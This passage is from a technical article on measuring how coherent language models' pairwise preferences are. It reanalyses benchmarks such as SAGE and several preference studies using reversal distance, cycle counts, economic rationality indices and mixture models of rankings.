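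| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning improved the scores of five of the six models, and the three GPT-5.4 models gained the most. Size had a less consistent effect. GPT-5.4 scored below its smaller Mini version in both columns, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 60.0% without reasoning. These results count against a simple rule that larger models are more coherent. But Ajavi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

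The models' choices were far from random. When comparing two tiers of the same ladder directly, the models chose the intended one 97.3% of the time on average. There was a statistically significant upward trend in 77.2% of the curves. For 95.1% of combinations of model and ladder, the tier number helped predict the answers to comparisons held out from the fit.

Ajavi and colleagues also report large differences between topics. Without reasoning, the average was 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. However, personal freedom has only three ladders, religion has one, and life and species has four, so a few awkward statements could explain the gaps.

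### Why strict monotonicity is not the reversal distance

Neither strict monotonicity nor the reversal distance can be calculated from the other. A falling curve creates a cycle only in some cases. If a model prefers tier 5 to tier 4, tier 4 to a fixed statement, and that statement to tier 5, these preferences form a cycle. But if tier 4 beats the statement in 100% of trials and tier 5 beats it in 90%, the curve falls and so fails strict monotonicity, even though both majority preferences fit one ranking.

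Suppose a model ranks the seven tiers as intended. Then calling all seven better than a fixed statement, or all seven worse, whichever fits more of the answers, contradicts at most three of the seven majority answers. Since 40.5% of curves fail, the average result is compatible with reversing anywhere from 0% to 17% of the comparisons between tiers and fixed statements. If every failing curve needed exactly one reversal, the share would be 5.8%.

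The two measures also treat an unexpected order differently. A model that consistently preferred the "worse" tiers could have a reversal distance of zero, but every curve that changed at all would fail. Something like this may have happened with the lowest scorer, GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The paper's appendix describes the model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction. This is hard to reconcile with the main table, where 87% of the model's curves have a significant upward trend.

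Easy comparisons can also raise a monotonicity score. If a fixed statement is better than all seven tiers, a model can choose it every time, and the resulting flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Some of the difference between models' scores may come from how often the tiers are close in value to the fixed statements for each model.

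The study is good evidence that models respond less regularly to small improvements than a simple utility function would predict. It doesn't show that the earlier study's choices were far from a coherent ranking. The researchers acknowledge that some neighbouring tiers may look the same to a model, so a dip may be a near-tie rather than a reversal of values. They also didn't compare the 30 fixed statements with each other, so for each ladder the data cover only 231 of the 666 pairs among its 37 options.

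A set of options can easily fill up with simple comparisons. For example, 17 of the excluded statements offer "you" sums of money from $1 to $100 million, and a model can answer all 136 pairs among them by checking which number is larger. If a 50-option test included all 17, those pairs would be 11% of the total.

### Rules for choosing the options

1. Define the pool before collecting any answers. It can be an existing list, such as the 510 outcomes, or everything that meets a written rule. If a language model writes the options, publish the prompt and all of its output, including anything removed later.

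2. Draw the test options from the pool at random and publish the list. If the pool covers several topics, drawing from each in proportion to its size prevents one topic from dominating by chance. Two or three separate samples show how much the result depends on the draw.

3. Merge duplicates before sampling, or weight them as above. The decision should rest on the wording and meaning of the options and not on the model's choices, because removing options that cause cycles would lower the distance by design.

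4. Report results by difficulty as well as for the whole set. One way is to sort the options into bands of similar value using human ratings or another model's, then compute the distance within each band. Using the tested model's own close votes to define difficulty would be circular, since those are the pairs where its answers already conflict. SAGE, a benchmark for AI judges, has separate easy and hard sets.

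5. Compare models only on identical sets of options and pairs. If one model refuses some questions, leave those pairs out for both. If one test used 200 options and another used a random 50 of them, compare the second result with the first model's results on the same 50. Even an identical set can be harder for one model than for another, because a clear choice for the first may be a near-tie for the second.

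## Scores published for AI models and how to read them

The published score closest to a reversal distance comes from SAGE, a benchmark for AI models that judge other models' answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it from 650 questions with six answers each, and describe it in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* The judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and picks the better answer or declares a tie each time, which gives 30 judgements per question. The score is the smallest number of those judgements that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The published figures are averages over the questions.

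Each question has an easy set and a hard set of answers. Six models of clearly different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama-3.2-1B, wrote the answers in the easy set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set, so they tend to be closer in quality. Twenty researchers compared a sample of the pairs, taking an average of 7.3 minutes per easy pair and 10.4 minutes per hard pair.

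| Judge | Easy sets | Hard sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.091 | 4.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.326 | 4.350 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.485 | 5.183 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.919 | 6.078 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.759 | 6.362 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.448 | 6.435 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.091 | 6.571 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.158 | 6.700 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.380 | 7.446 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.430 | 7.687 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.485 | 7.756 |
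| GPT-4o mini | 2.496 | 7.865 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.410 | 8.869 |
| Human annotators | 2.239 | 6.523 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores are 3.6% and 13.6% of the 30 judgements. All 13 models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are not a guide to current models.

According to the paper's abstract, the top performers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed its verdict with the presentation order on 25.0% of hard pairs. But the results table lists 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, which ranks eighth of the 13 models.

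The scores barely change when the same test is repeated. Over ten runs each, two Qwen models' scores had standard deviations of about 0.03 and 0.04. Two changes to the setup also had little effect. Qwen3-4B's hard score stayed between 5.93 and 5.98 as its temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and replacing the hard answers with ones written by Qwen3-235B raised a judge's score only from 6.078 to 6.109.

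Changing how the judge answers matters much more. In the main runs, each judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. Without the explanation, Qwen3-30B's hard score rose from 6.435 to 9.780, moving it from sixth place to last, while DeepSeek-V3's dropped from 7.446 to 5.504, moving it from ninth place to third. A model's rank therefore depends partly on the prompt.

### Order flips make up most of the SAGE score

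SAGE counts the two presentation orders separately, so every order flip forces at least one change, as explained earlier. With 15 pairs per question, flips alone force a score of at least 15 times the flip rate. (SAGE also counts a change from a win to a tie as a flip.)

The minimum and the remainder in the next table are calculated from the averages in the paper's tables. Feng and colleagues do not report this breakdown.

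| Judge and answer set | Flip rate | Minimum from flips | Published score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 7.2% | 1.08 | 1.091 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 25.0% | 3.75 | 4.079 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat, hard | 43.6% | 6.54 | 6.700 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hard | 46.0% | 6.90 | 7.756 | 0.86 |
| Humans, easy | 14.5% | 2.18 | 2.239 | 0.06 |
| Humans, hard | 33.2% | 4.98 | 6.523 | 1.54 |

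Across the 13 models, flips force between 89% and 98% of the hard score, and an even larger part of most easy scores.

The remainder has two sources. A stable pair, which gets the same verdict in both orders, adds two if the nearest ranking contradicts it. A flipped pair adds one more, beyond the one already counted, if the ranking matches neither judgement. This can happen when the judge prefers X in one order and calls a tie in the other, but the ranking puts Y above X.

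The average number of stable pairs that the nearest ranking contradicts is therefore at most half the remainder. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard sets, that is at most 0.16 of about 11 stable pairs per question, or 1.5%. The same calculation gives at most 0.9% for GPT-5-Chat and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. By this bound, GPT-5-Chat has the most coherent stable choices of the 13 models, although it is eighth by score. But it has fewer stable pairs than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the pairs that drop out are probably the hard ones, where cycles are most likely.

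Feng and colleagues present the flip rate as a measure of local consistency and the score as a measure of global coherence. In these data, the score is mostly the flip rate multiplied by 15. Their validation results fit this reading, because the score predicted the judges' error rates no better than the flip rate did on two collections of answers with human labels. On RewardBench2, the rank correlation with error rate was 0.890 for the flip rate and 0.879 for the score. On LLMBar, which includes answers written to look better than they are, it was 0.802 for the flip rate and 0.791 for the score.

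They also point out that correct judgements would form a ranking, so a judge must have made at least as many errors as its score. This bound is correct but can be very weak, because judges that always prefer the longer answer or always declare a tie can score zero. The main results table has no column for the tie rate, which would reveal judges that always declare a tie.

For comparison, a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 15. A judge that picks at random and never declares a tie flips on half the pairs, so it averages at least 7.5. Four of the 13 models score above 7.5 on the hard sets.

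Random variation probably explains little of the flipping, and a judge's response to presentation order is a more likely cause. Feng and colleagues had a judge evaluate each of 800 pairs 20 times, and estimate that a single verdict matches the judge's usual one at least 97% of the time. At that rate, chance would make two verdicts differ on at most about 6% of pairs. Flip rates on hard sets range from 25% to 57%, and lowering the temperature hardly changes them for the two models tested.

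### The human score measures agreement between people

For the human baseline, 20 graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions. The researchers gave the two presentation orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could rely on remembering an earlier verdict. Nobody judged two pairs from the same question in a row.

In this design, a flip between human verdicts means that two people disagreed, possibly because they value different things in an answer, whereas a model's flip means that one judge gave two different verdicts. Pooling different people's verdicts can also create cycles, as with the pooled wordings earlier.

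Qwen3-235B's flip rate on the hard sets, 33.1%, is almost the same as the human rate of 33.2%, but its remainder is 0.22, while the human remainder is 1.54. Pooling people with different standards would be expected to add incoherence, but the human sample is small and the difference could have other causes.

Feng and colleagues conclude that human judgement is not a reliable gold standard. Their data support this for labels that combine several annotators' verdicts, but don't show that a single person is less coherent than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing that would require the same person to judge every pair in both orders, with enough time in between to forget the first verdict.

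### What fixed rubrics changed

Feng and colleagues suspect that models judge by different criteria depending on which two answers they see, and call this "situational preference". To test this idea, the researchers had a model write one set of judging criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. On the hard sets, this lowered the flip rate by 16.1% and the score by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a flip rate of 40% would fall to about 34%.

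The gap between the two percentages suggests that the remainder grew when the judge used a fixed rubric. If the remainder had stayed the same or shrunk, it would have had to start at about a third of the score for the score to fall by only 11.0%. For the 13 models in the main table, it makes up at most 11% of the hard score. Some growth is natural, because fewer flips leave more stable pairs for a ranking to contradict.

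The rubrics clearly made verdicts more stable, which is useful in itself, but they are weaker evidence for situational preference. If criteria shift from one pair of answers to the next, stable verdicts on different pairs should contradict each other. But the improvement came from fewer flips, where the judge reverses its verdict on the same two answers.

### One question in fifty wordings

Blumer and colleagues report reversal shares directly, in an appendix to their study of subjective preferences. They asked a model to choose between numbers, invented city names and people's names, using 50 wordings of the same question. They combined the 50 answers by taking the majority separately for each presentation order.

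| Options | Share for the majority of 50 wordings | Range for single wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 17% | 0.2% to about 33% |
| Cities | 9% | not stated in the text |
| Names | 7% | 10% to 28%, apart from one wording |

This appendix doesn't include the model's name. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most likely candidate because it is the default elsewhere in the paper and the only model in many of its figures, but these shares aren't a confirmed result for it.

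The data come from the older dataset, which covers every pair once in each order and uses names generated by a language model instead of US census names. Figures from the main experiment, such as how often each model prefers larger numbers, come from a different set of comparisons.

As with SAGE, both presentation orders count, so every share includes half the flip rate. A flip rate of 34% alone would produce the 17% for numbers. Blumer and colleagues say that order effects make the single-wording answers less consistent, but the shares alone don't show how much incoherence would remain without those effects.

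All these shares are upper bounds because the rankings came from the greedy heuristic of Eades, Lin and Smyth. Blumer and colleagues also ran the heuristic on 50 graphs with the same pairs but random arrows. Every wording gave a lower share than random answers did. This rules out pure guessing, but guessing is easy to rule out when there are many options, as the earlier benchmarks showed.

For numbers, the wording "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?" gave the most coherent answers, with a share of 0.2%. The model almost always answered it by numerical order. With the wording "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", the share was a third. Similarly, under the wording that was the exception among the names, the model chose alphabetically nearly every time. Sorting is an easy way to be coherent, so a near-zero share may only mean that the model took the question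 as a request to sort.

Combining the wordings helped with names, where the majority share is lower than that of every wording except the alphabetical one. For numbers, the majority was far less coherent than the best single wording. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that different prompts made no material difference to Qwen3-4B's scores on SAGE. Wording may have mattered much less in their study because a model has more to go on when judging an answer to a factual question than when choosing a favourite number.

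### Studies that count cycles

Other researchers report how often cycles appear, which doesn't require finding the nearest coherent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measured coherence by the probability that a model's preferences among three options form a cycle, and found that this probability falls as models become more capable. The options were descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and the models only had to state which they preferred.

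Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the measurement on 20 models from ten developers, but required each model to carry out whichever task it picked. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. The experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, with 900 choices between questions from different categories. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this study covers a newer generation than SAGE does.

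More capable models produced fewer cycles. The correlation between capability, measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and cycle probability was −0.67. But the experiment showed the two options in a random order, so position bias alone could produce cycles. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models with a strong position bias, meaning those that would choose the same position at least about 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive.

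| Experiment | All 20 models | Without strongly position-biased models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to answer | −0.67 | −0.60 (14 models) |
| Occupational tasks | not given in the main text | −0.25 (13 models) |

For questions, most of the link remains, although the rank correlation weakens from −0.65 to −0.43 and is no longer statistically significant. For occupational tasks, taken from the GDPval benchmark, the remaining correlation is indistinguishable from zero. With only 13 models, a moderate link could easily go undetected.

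Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider choices with cycles incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair description of the choices, but it is less convincing as evidence that capable models have more coherent values, since a model could improve its score just by becoming less sensitive to the order of the options. Asking about each pair in both orders would separate the two explanations.

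The choice of pairs also affects the scores. The models never had to choose between two questions from the same category, and their preferences between categories were often very strong. The gap between the most and least popular categories typically corresponded to a 97% chance of choosing the more popular one. Closer choices within a category, such as between two requests for relationship advice, might have produced more cycles.

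A third cycle rate comes from research on AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts are used to train another. *Voting with the Graph*, by Liu and colleagues, reports cycle rates of 5–9% for sets of four answers, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A later section of the paper gives 6.7% as the maximum for leading judges, which is inconsistent with the top of that range.

These rates convert exactly into average reversal distances, because a set of four options never needs more than one reversal. Dividing by the six pairs in each set gives 0.8% for GPT-5.2 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 10.4% for coin tosses. The study drew no arrow for ties, which made up about 8% of the verdicts on average, and this can only have lowered the numbers. The conversion fails for five or more options, because a set with a cycle may then need one reversal or several.

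### Why the figures have no common scale

These methods can give very different results for a judge with fixed habits. Suppose a judge ranks six answers from 1 to 6 and follows that ranking on 11 of the 15 pairs. On the other four (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 5 and 6), it always picks whichever answer is shown first.

| Measure | Result for this judge |
|---|---|
| SAGE's method, with both orders counted separately | 4 of 30 judgements, or 13% |
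| Reversal share after leaving out flipped pairs | 0% |
| Reversal share with one random order per pair | 3.3% on average |
| Proportion of cyclic triads, one random order per pair | 2.5% on average |
| Chance that the set contains a cycle, one random order per pair | 44% |

With one random order per pair, each of the four close pairs goes against the ranking half the time. Answers 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle only if both of their close pairs go against the ranking, which has a probability of 1/4. The same is true of answers 4, 5 and 6. The expected number of cyclic triads is therefore 0.5 out of 20, and the expected distance is 0.5 out of 15. The probability of at least one cycle is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16.

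So 44% and 0% can both accurately describe the same judge. Rescaling the published figures can't remove the difference, because the number of pairs that flipped and the number of reversals each set needed can't be calculated from an average cycle rate. Comparing each figure with the rate for random answers helps a little. Random answers make 25% of triads cyclic and put a cycle in 62.5% of sets of four, so a 5% rate is closer to random for triads than for sets of four. But the studies also used different options, and SAGE's easy and hard sets show that this alone can make a model's score almost four times as high.

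The raw answers would allow a fair comparison, and Feng and colleagues promise to release the model responses they collected. Each question has six answers, which can be ranked in only 4,683 ways if ties are allowed. A program could therefore check every ranking against the question's stable pairs and report the distance to the nearest one separately from the flip rate. The distance would be almost as easy to compute for *AI Revealed Preferences*. Each of its 900 choices matched questions with the same number in two categories, so the choices appear to form 20 separate tournaments of ten questions, which are small enough to compute each distance exactly.

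## What the distance says about an agent's preferences

Suppose a model's answers are 30 reversals from the nearest ranking. The distance doesn't explain why those 30 answers conflict with the ranking. They might be slips, traces of a second ranking, or parts of cycles that the model would repeat every time. The nearest ranking also may not match the model's actual preferences.

### Two economic measures that give the same number

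Economists reached the same number by asking how far a person's choices are from maximising any fixed preference. In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed measuring this by the smallest number of choices that must be discarded for the rest to fit a single preference. When every choice is between two options, discarding a choice means deleting its arrow. The minimum number of deletions equals the minimum number of reversals, so on a tournament their measure is the reversal distance.

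The swaps index, which Apesteguia and Ballester introduced in 2015, is another way to score choices from menus of any size. Under a given ranking, each choice scores one point for every option on the menu that the ranking places above the chosen one. The index is the lowest average score that any ranking achieves. When every menu has two options, a choice scores 1 if the ranking contradicts it and 0 otherwise, so the index equals the reversal share. The two economic measures can differ on larger menus, because picking the worst of three options counts as one discarded choice but two swaps.

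Apesteguia and Ballester proved that their index is the only one, apart from changes of scale, that meets seven conditions. For paired comparisons, five of them amount to the following:

- **Rationality:** the score is at its minimum exactly when some ranking fits every answer.
- **Neutrality:** renaming the options doesn't change the score.
- **Continuity:** a small change in how often each answer occurs changes the score only slightly.
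- **Concavity:** pooling two sets of answers never gives a share below the average of their separate shares, weighted by size.
- **Piecewise linearity:** as long as the same ranking stays nearest, the share changes in proportion to the frequency of the answers it contradicts.

The other two are more technical. Roughly, ordinal consistency requires that the penalty for a mistake depend only on how the ranking orders the options, and disjoint composition requires that picking a poor option from a large menu carry the same total penalty as picking it from each of the smaller menus that make up the large one. Disjoint composition has no effect on pairs, which can't be split.

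Neutrality is the easiest of these to dispute, because it ignores the stakes. A cycle among three ice-cream flavours has a distance of 1, and so does a cycle among three medical treatments. Giving higher-stakes pairs more weight would fix this, but vote margins don't measure stakes. A model might pick vanilla over chocolate ten times out of ten and split 6–4 on which patient to treat, so weighting by margin would make the ice-cream pair count five times as much as the patient pair. Weights that reflect the stakes have to come from outside the model's answers, and choosing them is a value judgement.

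### Reversals and triads

Counting cyclic triads is easier than finding the nearest ranking, but two sets of choices at the same distance from a ranking can have very different counts. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give an example in *Transitivity of Preferences* with the numbers 0 to 101, where larger numbers normally win. If the only exception is that 0 beats 2, there is one cyclic triad. If the only exception is that 0 beats 101, there are 100, one for each number in between. Both sets of choices are one reversal from the usual order. With n options, a single reversal between the first and the last creates n − 2 cyclic triads.

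The triad count penalises a reversed pair according to how many options the experimenter happened to place between the two. Reversing 0 and 101 creates 100 triads if the test includes every option between them, but only one if it includes just 50. The distance is 1 in both cases. It is reasonable to treat preferring the worst option to the best as a bigger failure than confusing two neighbours, and an experimenter who wants the measure to reflect this can give each pair a weight based on independent ratings of the options.

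### When several rankings are equally near

A lone cyclic triad has three nearest rankings. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, these rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B.

| Nearest ranking | Answer it overrides |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A |
| B, C, A | A over B |
| C, A, B | B over C |

Each option comes first in one ranking and last in another. The answers therefore don't show which option the model values most.

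This problem can remain even when the score is low. Suppose each of these three options beats 47 others, and those 47 are in perfect order. The reversal share is 1 out of 1,225, or less than 0.1%, but there are still three candidates for the model's favourite.

niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a draft on the forum LessWrong, treats the nearest ranking as a repair. Given an agent with inconsistent preferences, the task is to find consistent ones that change as little as possible. The method adds and removes the fewest arrows needed to produce a complete ranking. Reversing an arrow takes two edits, a removal and an addition, so for a tournament the number of edits is twice the reversal distance.

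In a later post, niplav proves that the removed arrows always form a minimum feedback arc set, and calls the number of rankings tied for nearest the graph's "confusion". Confusion is 1 for a graph that is already a ranking, 3 for a cyclic triad, and n! for a graph with n options and no arrows. In a sample of small graphs in the draft, average confusion rose with the number of options. niplav conjectures that the average grows without limit but could not prove this. These averages include graphs with missing or two-way arrows, so they don't directly describe tournaments.

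The repair preserves some of the agent's clear preferences. If every option in one group beats every option outside it, all the nearest rankings keep that group on top. But the repair can override preferences that are coherent on their own. In the earlier A-to-E example, the choice of E over A conflicts with nothing until a third option is considered, yet the only nearest ranking reverses it. If that was the one answer the agent had thought about carefully, the repair reverses the wrong preference. A reader of the draft similarly objected that resolving conflicts in human preferences should take account of what people want their preferences to be.

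Returning several rankings, so that each coherent subset is preserved in at least one, can soon require an unmanageable number. niplav proves that a stack of k cyclic triads, where each triad beats all those below it, needs at least 1.5^k rankings. Twenty triads, or 60 options, would need more than 3,000.

niplav also found no satisfactory method for preferences between gambles. An agent might prefer a 75% chance of A (and otherwise B) to a 25% chance, but prefer a 30% chance of A to a 70% chance. A single arrow between A and B can't represent both preferences, even with a weight on it. An agent can therefore have a distance of zero on certain outcomes and still choose inconsistently as soon as probabilities are involved.

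### How coherent rankings produce a cycle

Random error can produce a positive distance, which is why the noisy agent served as a baseline earlier. Cycles can also appear without errors if the ranking behind the answers changes.

Suppose an agent holds the ranking A, B, C and picks A over B and B over C. It then switches to the ranking C, B, A and picks C over A. Each choice follows from a coherent ranking, but together the three choices form a cycle.

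Two rankings are enough to produce a majority cycle here because they were used to answer different questions. If each had been used for all three pairs, the majority would follow the more common ranking, or every pair would tie if the two were equally common. A majority cycle would then require at least three rankings.

The ranking may change with the context. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week, each time at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches near the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, the business library (B) on Wednesdays and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays. By distance, her rankings on the three days are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, like those of the three pooled wordings earlier. She therefore chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her majority graph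 is a cyclic triad, although she follows one sensible rule throughout. For a language model, the context might be the wording of the question or the presentation order, which accounts for most of the scores on SAGE.

Values can also drift during a test. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives the example of someone choosing among five gambles, from A, with the best odds and the smallest prize, to E, with the worst odds and the largest prize. As the person gradually pays less attention to the odds, their ranking changes from A, B, C, D, E to B, C, A, D, E, then to D, C, E, B, A, and finally to E, D, C, B, A. Each ranking is coherent, but answers from different parts of the session may form cycles when combined.

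### The debate about human choices

Psychologists have argued about these explanations for decades. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky asked eight people to choose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five, showing each pair 20 times. He took the gamble a person chose more often in each pair as the one they preferred, and concluded that some people had cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues object that cycles in these majority choices can come from someone who, like the adviser, has a coherent ranking at every moment.

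They instead test whether any mixture of coherent rankings could produce the observed rates. Let P_xy be the probability of choosing x over y. If each answer follows a ranking drawn at random from the same mixture, then

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

At least P_xy + P_yz − 1 of the mixture must consist of rankings that place x above y and y above z. These rankings also place x above z, so P_xz must be at least P_xy + P_yz − 1. For up to five options, any set of rates that satisfies this inequality for every x, y and z can come from a mixture of rankings.

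The adviser's rates just pass, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague of hers chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. He fails, because a mixture would require at least 80% on the last pair. Yet his majority graph is a perfect ranking with a distance of 0, while hers has a distance of 1. The majority distance is therefore a poor test of whether an agent is coherent at each moment. (The colleague could still have a single ranking and make more mistakes on the last pair. The inequalities leave no room for error.)

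When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, only one of the eight people broke the inequalities by more than chance would explain, even though Tversky had picked the eight from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles. In a new experiment, 18 unselected people chose among three sets of five gambles, again with 20 repeats per pair. Of the 54 sets of results, two broke the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same person. Those two contained 29 and 46 cyclic triads over the 20 rounds of questions, but 12 of the other 52 contained more than 29. A high cycle count therefore did not show that mixtures of rankings had failed to fit the choices.

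Birnbaum agrees that there is little evidence for Tversky's cycles, but argues that choice rates alone can't settle the matter. He invents two datasets of 100 rounds, where each round covers the three pairs among A, B and C once. Every round follows a coherent ranking in the first dataset and forms a cycle in the second, with 66 cycles in one direction and 34 in the other. The choice rates are almost identical, at 66%, 67% and 33% in the first dataset and 66%, 66% and 34% in the second, and both sets of rates satisfy the inequalities.

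### Scoring rounds separately and together

Computing the distance for each round as well as for the pool distinguishes Birnbaum's two datasets. It also helps to compare the rounds with shuffled ones, made by randomly reassigning each pair's 100 answers to rounds. The table adds three other cases. Each case has 100 rounds and 300 answers.

| What produced the answers | Rounds' distances added up | The same after shuffling | Distance of all 300 answers |
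|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with 10% random errors | about 9 | about 9 | about 30 |
| Three rankings, one for each round | 0 | about 33 | 132 |
| Three rankings, with a new draw for every answer | about 33 | about 33 | about 130 |
| Two opposite cycles, one for each round | 100 | about 33 | 134 |
| The same cycle in every round | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The distance for the pooled rounds is never less than the sum of the rounds' separate distances, because the pool is measured against a single ranking, while each round is measured against its own nearest ranking. The two are equal exactly when one ranking is nearest in every round. Random errors can leave the rounds without a shared nearest ranking, so a gap alone doesn't show that the agent's values changed.

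Shuffling is more informative. If the real rounds are clearly more coherent than the shuffled ones, some ranking lasted long enough to guide several answers. The timing of the rounds can then help explain why the rankings differed. If values drift, rounds close together in time should agree more than rounds far apart, but if context is responsible, rounds in the same context should agree regardless of when they took place.

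Birnbaum found signs of drift in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of the 18 people, answers from two rounds agreed less the further apart the rounds were. This conflicts with the assumption that every answer is an independent draw from a fixed mixture. Birnbaum prefers the true and error model described earlier, in which a person's preferences stay fixed within a block of questions but may change between blocks.

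This test works less well for language models. Experimenters often ask each question in a new conversation, so a fixed model carries nothing over from one answer to the next. Grouping such answers into rounds is arbitrary, and shuffling them makes no systematic difference. Rounds are informative only if something distinguishes them, such as the wording, a model update or a long shared conversation. In a shared conversation, however, the model can see its earlier answers and may try to stay consistent with them.

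### Several orderings in one language model

Chawla and colleagues argue that a language model's inconsistent choices come from several coherent orderings, an idea they call a "parliament of thoughts". Their evidence is the comparisons described earlier, which cover seven open-weight models with about 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks.

They began with the earlier test of whether A beats C often enough, given how often A beats B and B beats C. The test sorts the items by average win rate and averages the shortfall over every set of three. To see how large the average shortfall would be by chance, they fitted a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the gap between the two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

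All 28 combinations of model and task failed the test, but the excess over the level expected from noise ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

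These results count against explaining the choices with one score per item and the same kind of noise on every pair. They don't count against every explanation based on a single ranking, because the earlier agent, which had a coherent ranking but found A and C hard to compare, would also fail the test.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the model picks ordering k with probability π_k. It then tosses a coin with probability α_k, and otherwise favours the item with the higher score θ in that ordering. The chance of choosing item i over item j is

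$$\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

The next table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Asterisks mark the four fits with convergence warnings, which mean the sampling program may not have explored the possible solutions properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
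|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The highest counts, 4.89 and 4.86, also warrant caution. They are close to the limit of five, and in simulations with known answers the method became less accurate with five orderings. It also performed poorly when coin tosses dominated the data.

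Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, and better in many. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. They were small or absent for jokes and populations, although several models appear to have more than one ordering on those tasks too.

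However, a mixture can't be the whole explanation. Eight of the 28 fits produced a single ordering, yet all eight combinations failed the test for a single noisy ordering, including Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. Something else must cause Gemma's inconsistencies there, perhaps errors that depend on the particular pair. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate multiple orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

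Birnbaum's objection also applies here, because the mixture is fitted to the total wins for each pair, and different combinations of coherent and cyclic patterns can produce the same totals. The study compares a mixture of several orderings with a single ordering, but not with a mixture that includes cycles.

Even where the orderings are real, they may not be values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, as opposed to the plural values they see in the moral dilemmas. The same statistics describe both, so telling them apart depends on what the items are and how one reads the orderings. Chawla and colleagues list the lack of independent evidence for the orderings as a limitation.

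### What a low score leaves open

A low distance doesn't show that a model's values are good. Reversing every arrow turns each ranking upside down without changing the distance. On the runaway-car dilemmas, a model that always spares children and a model that always sacrifices them could both score zero.

It doesn't show that the values are stable either. Birnbaum reports that in an earlier study with Bahra, a few people's choices perfectly fitted one ranking for at least two rounds and later the opposite ranking for at least two rounds. The distance is zero in each of those rounds.

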